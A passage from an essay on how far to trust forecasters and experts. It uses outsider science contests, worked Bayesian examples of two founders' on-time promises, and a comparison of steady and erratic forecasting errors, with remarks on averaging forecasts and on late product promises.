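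There is also evidence that outsiders can solve problems that insiders could not. Jeppesen and Lakhani, in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 contests in which companies published scientific problems from their laboratories and more than 12,000 scientists took part. Scientists were more likely to win the further the problem was from their own field, apparently because they thought about it differently. Related research found that outside scientists solved 29.5% of problems that companies' laboratories had failed to solve.

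In these contests, unlike in public commentary, the scientists chose problems they thought they could solve, and judges who did not know their names tested the solutions. A company could throw away dozens of bad ideas and keep one good one. If the entrants had instead announced their answers to millions of followers, the public would have heard mostly wrong answers. The results are a good reason to let outsiders propose ideas, but not to believe those ideas before anyone has checked them.

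Outsiders may also need to focus on one field to succeed. Pacific Standard's *How to Win a Science Contest* describes a study in which outsiders did best with that focus, while insiders did best when they looked for ideas in many fields. Someone who comments on a crime, a virus and a war within three days is not focusing on one field.

### How much should a promise change a listener's mind?

A listener can allow for a speaker's habits by asking how often she makes the same claim in cases where it proves false. Suppose 20 of every 100 ambitious projects meet their deadlines, and two founders each promise on-time delivery for 90% of the projects that will be on time. The more eager founder also promises it for 70% of the projects that will be late, while the more selective founder does so for only 20% of them.

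| Out of 100 projects | Eager founder | Selective founder |
|---|---|---|
| Promises kept | 18 | 18 |
| Promises broken | 56 | 16 |
| Chance of success after a promise | 24% | 53% |
| Chance of success without a promise | 8% | 3% |

Before hearing anything, the listener should give a project a 20% chance. The eager founder's promise raises that only to 24%, because she makes promises about most projects whatever their prospects. Her promise has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. The selective founder's promise has a ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and raises the chance to 53%.

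We learn more when the eager founder declines to promise a project than when she promises one. She promises nearly everything, so if she won't promise a project, our estimate of its chance of success falls from 20% to 8%.

By the same figures, one bad call should only slightly lower a listener's confidence in a founder's next promise. Suppose she thinks the founder is equally likely to be eager or selective. She should give a promised project a 33% chance of finishing on time. She then follows one project, which the founder promises to finish on time and doesn't. An eager founder is 3.5 times as likely as a selective one to make a promise about a project that fails, so the chance that the founder is eager rises from 50% to 78%. But her estimate for the next promised project falls only from 33% to 28%.

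The estimate should fall less if the next promise is about a different subject. If there is a 50% chance that the founder's habits are the same on both subjects, and they are otherwise unrelated, the broken promise lowers the estimate only from 33% to 30%. The 50% is made up, and research on overconfidence as a trait does not provide a better figure, but the effect would be small even if the habits were always the same.

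This assumes that the listener chose the project before she knew how it would end. A bad call is weaker evidence if she heard about it because it became notorious. Someone who makes 50 independent public judgements, each with a 95% chance of being right, still has a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong. The listener therefore learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person has made a mistake.

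How a speaker went wrong can be more useful to know than the fact that she was wrong. If she was nearly certain because she ignored a base rate that anyone could look up, the listener has some reason to check whether her business forecasts ignore base rates too.

### Errors that a listener can correct

A forecaster who is always wrong in the same way can be very useful. Suppose two founders have each finished four projects, on average six months late.

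| | Months late on each project | Typical error | Typical error after adding six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady founder | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6.0 months | 0.7 months |
| Erratic founder | −6, 0, 12, 18 | 11.2 months | 9.5 months |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, and −6 means six months early.)

A listener can remove nearly all of the error in the steady founder's dates by adding six months to them. The same correction helps only a little with the erratic founder, because her date doesn't indicate whether a project will be early or very late, so the listener can only allow for a wide range of dates. In practice, four projects would be too few to establish either pattern, and a correction usually fits the projects used to calculate it better than it fits the next one.

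Unsystematic error is common even among professionals. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, then tested the clinicians and their models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They used no extra information, but they applied the same weights every time.

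A listener can reduce unsystematic errors by averaging several people's forecasts, though she cannot correct them in one person's forecast. If five forecasters each had a typical error of 9.5 months and their errors were independent, the typical error of their average would be about 4.2 months. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman gave the example of people guessing how many coins are in a jar. The average improves as more people guess separately, but it improves much less if they hear one another's guesses.

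Correcting for a steady bias has limits. A founder who learns that everyone adds six months to her dates may start announcing even earlier ones. Her bias may also change when she moves to a new kind of product. Todd observes that what AI company leaders promise in six months tends to arrive in six to 18 months. That is a useful correction, but it comes from a period of unusually fast progress.

Some of Musk's promises have come true late and others have not come true at all, so adding months to his dates is not enough to correct them. A customer deciding whether to wait for a promised product needs to estimate the chance that it will ever arrive, as well as how late it might be.
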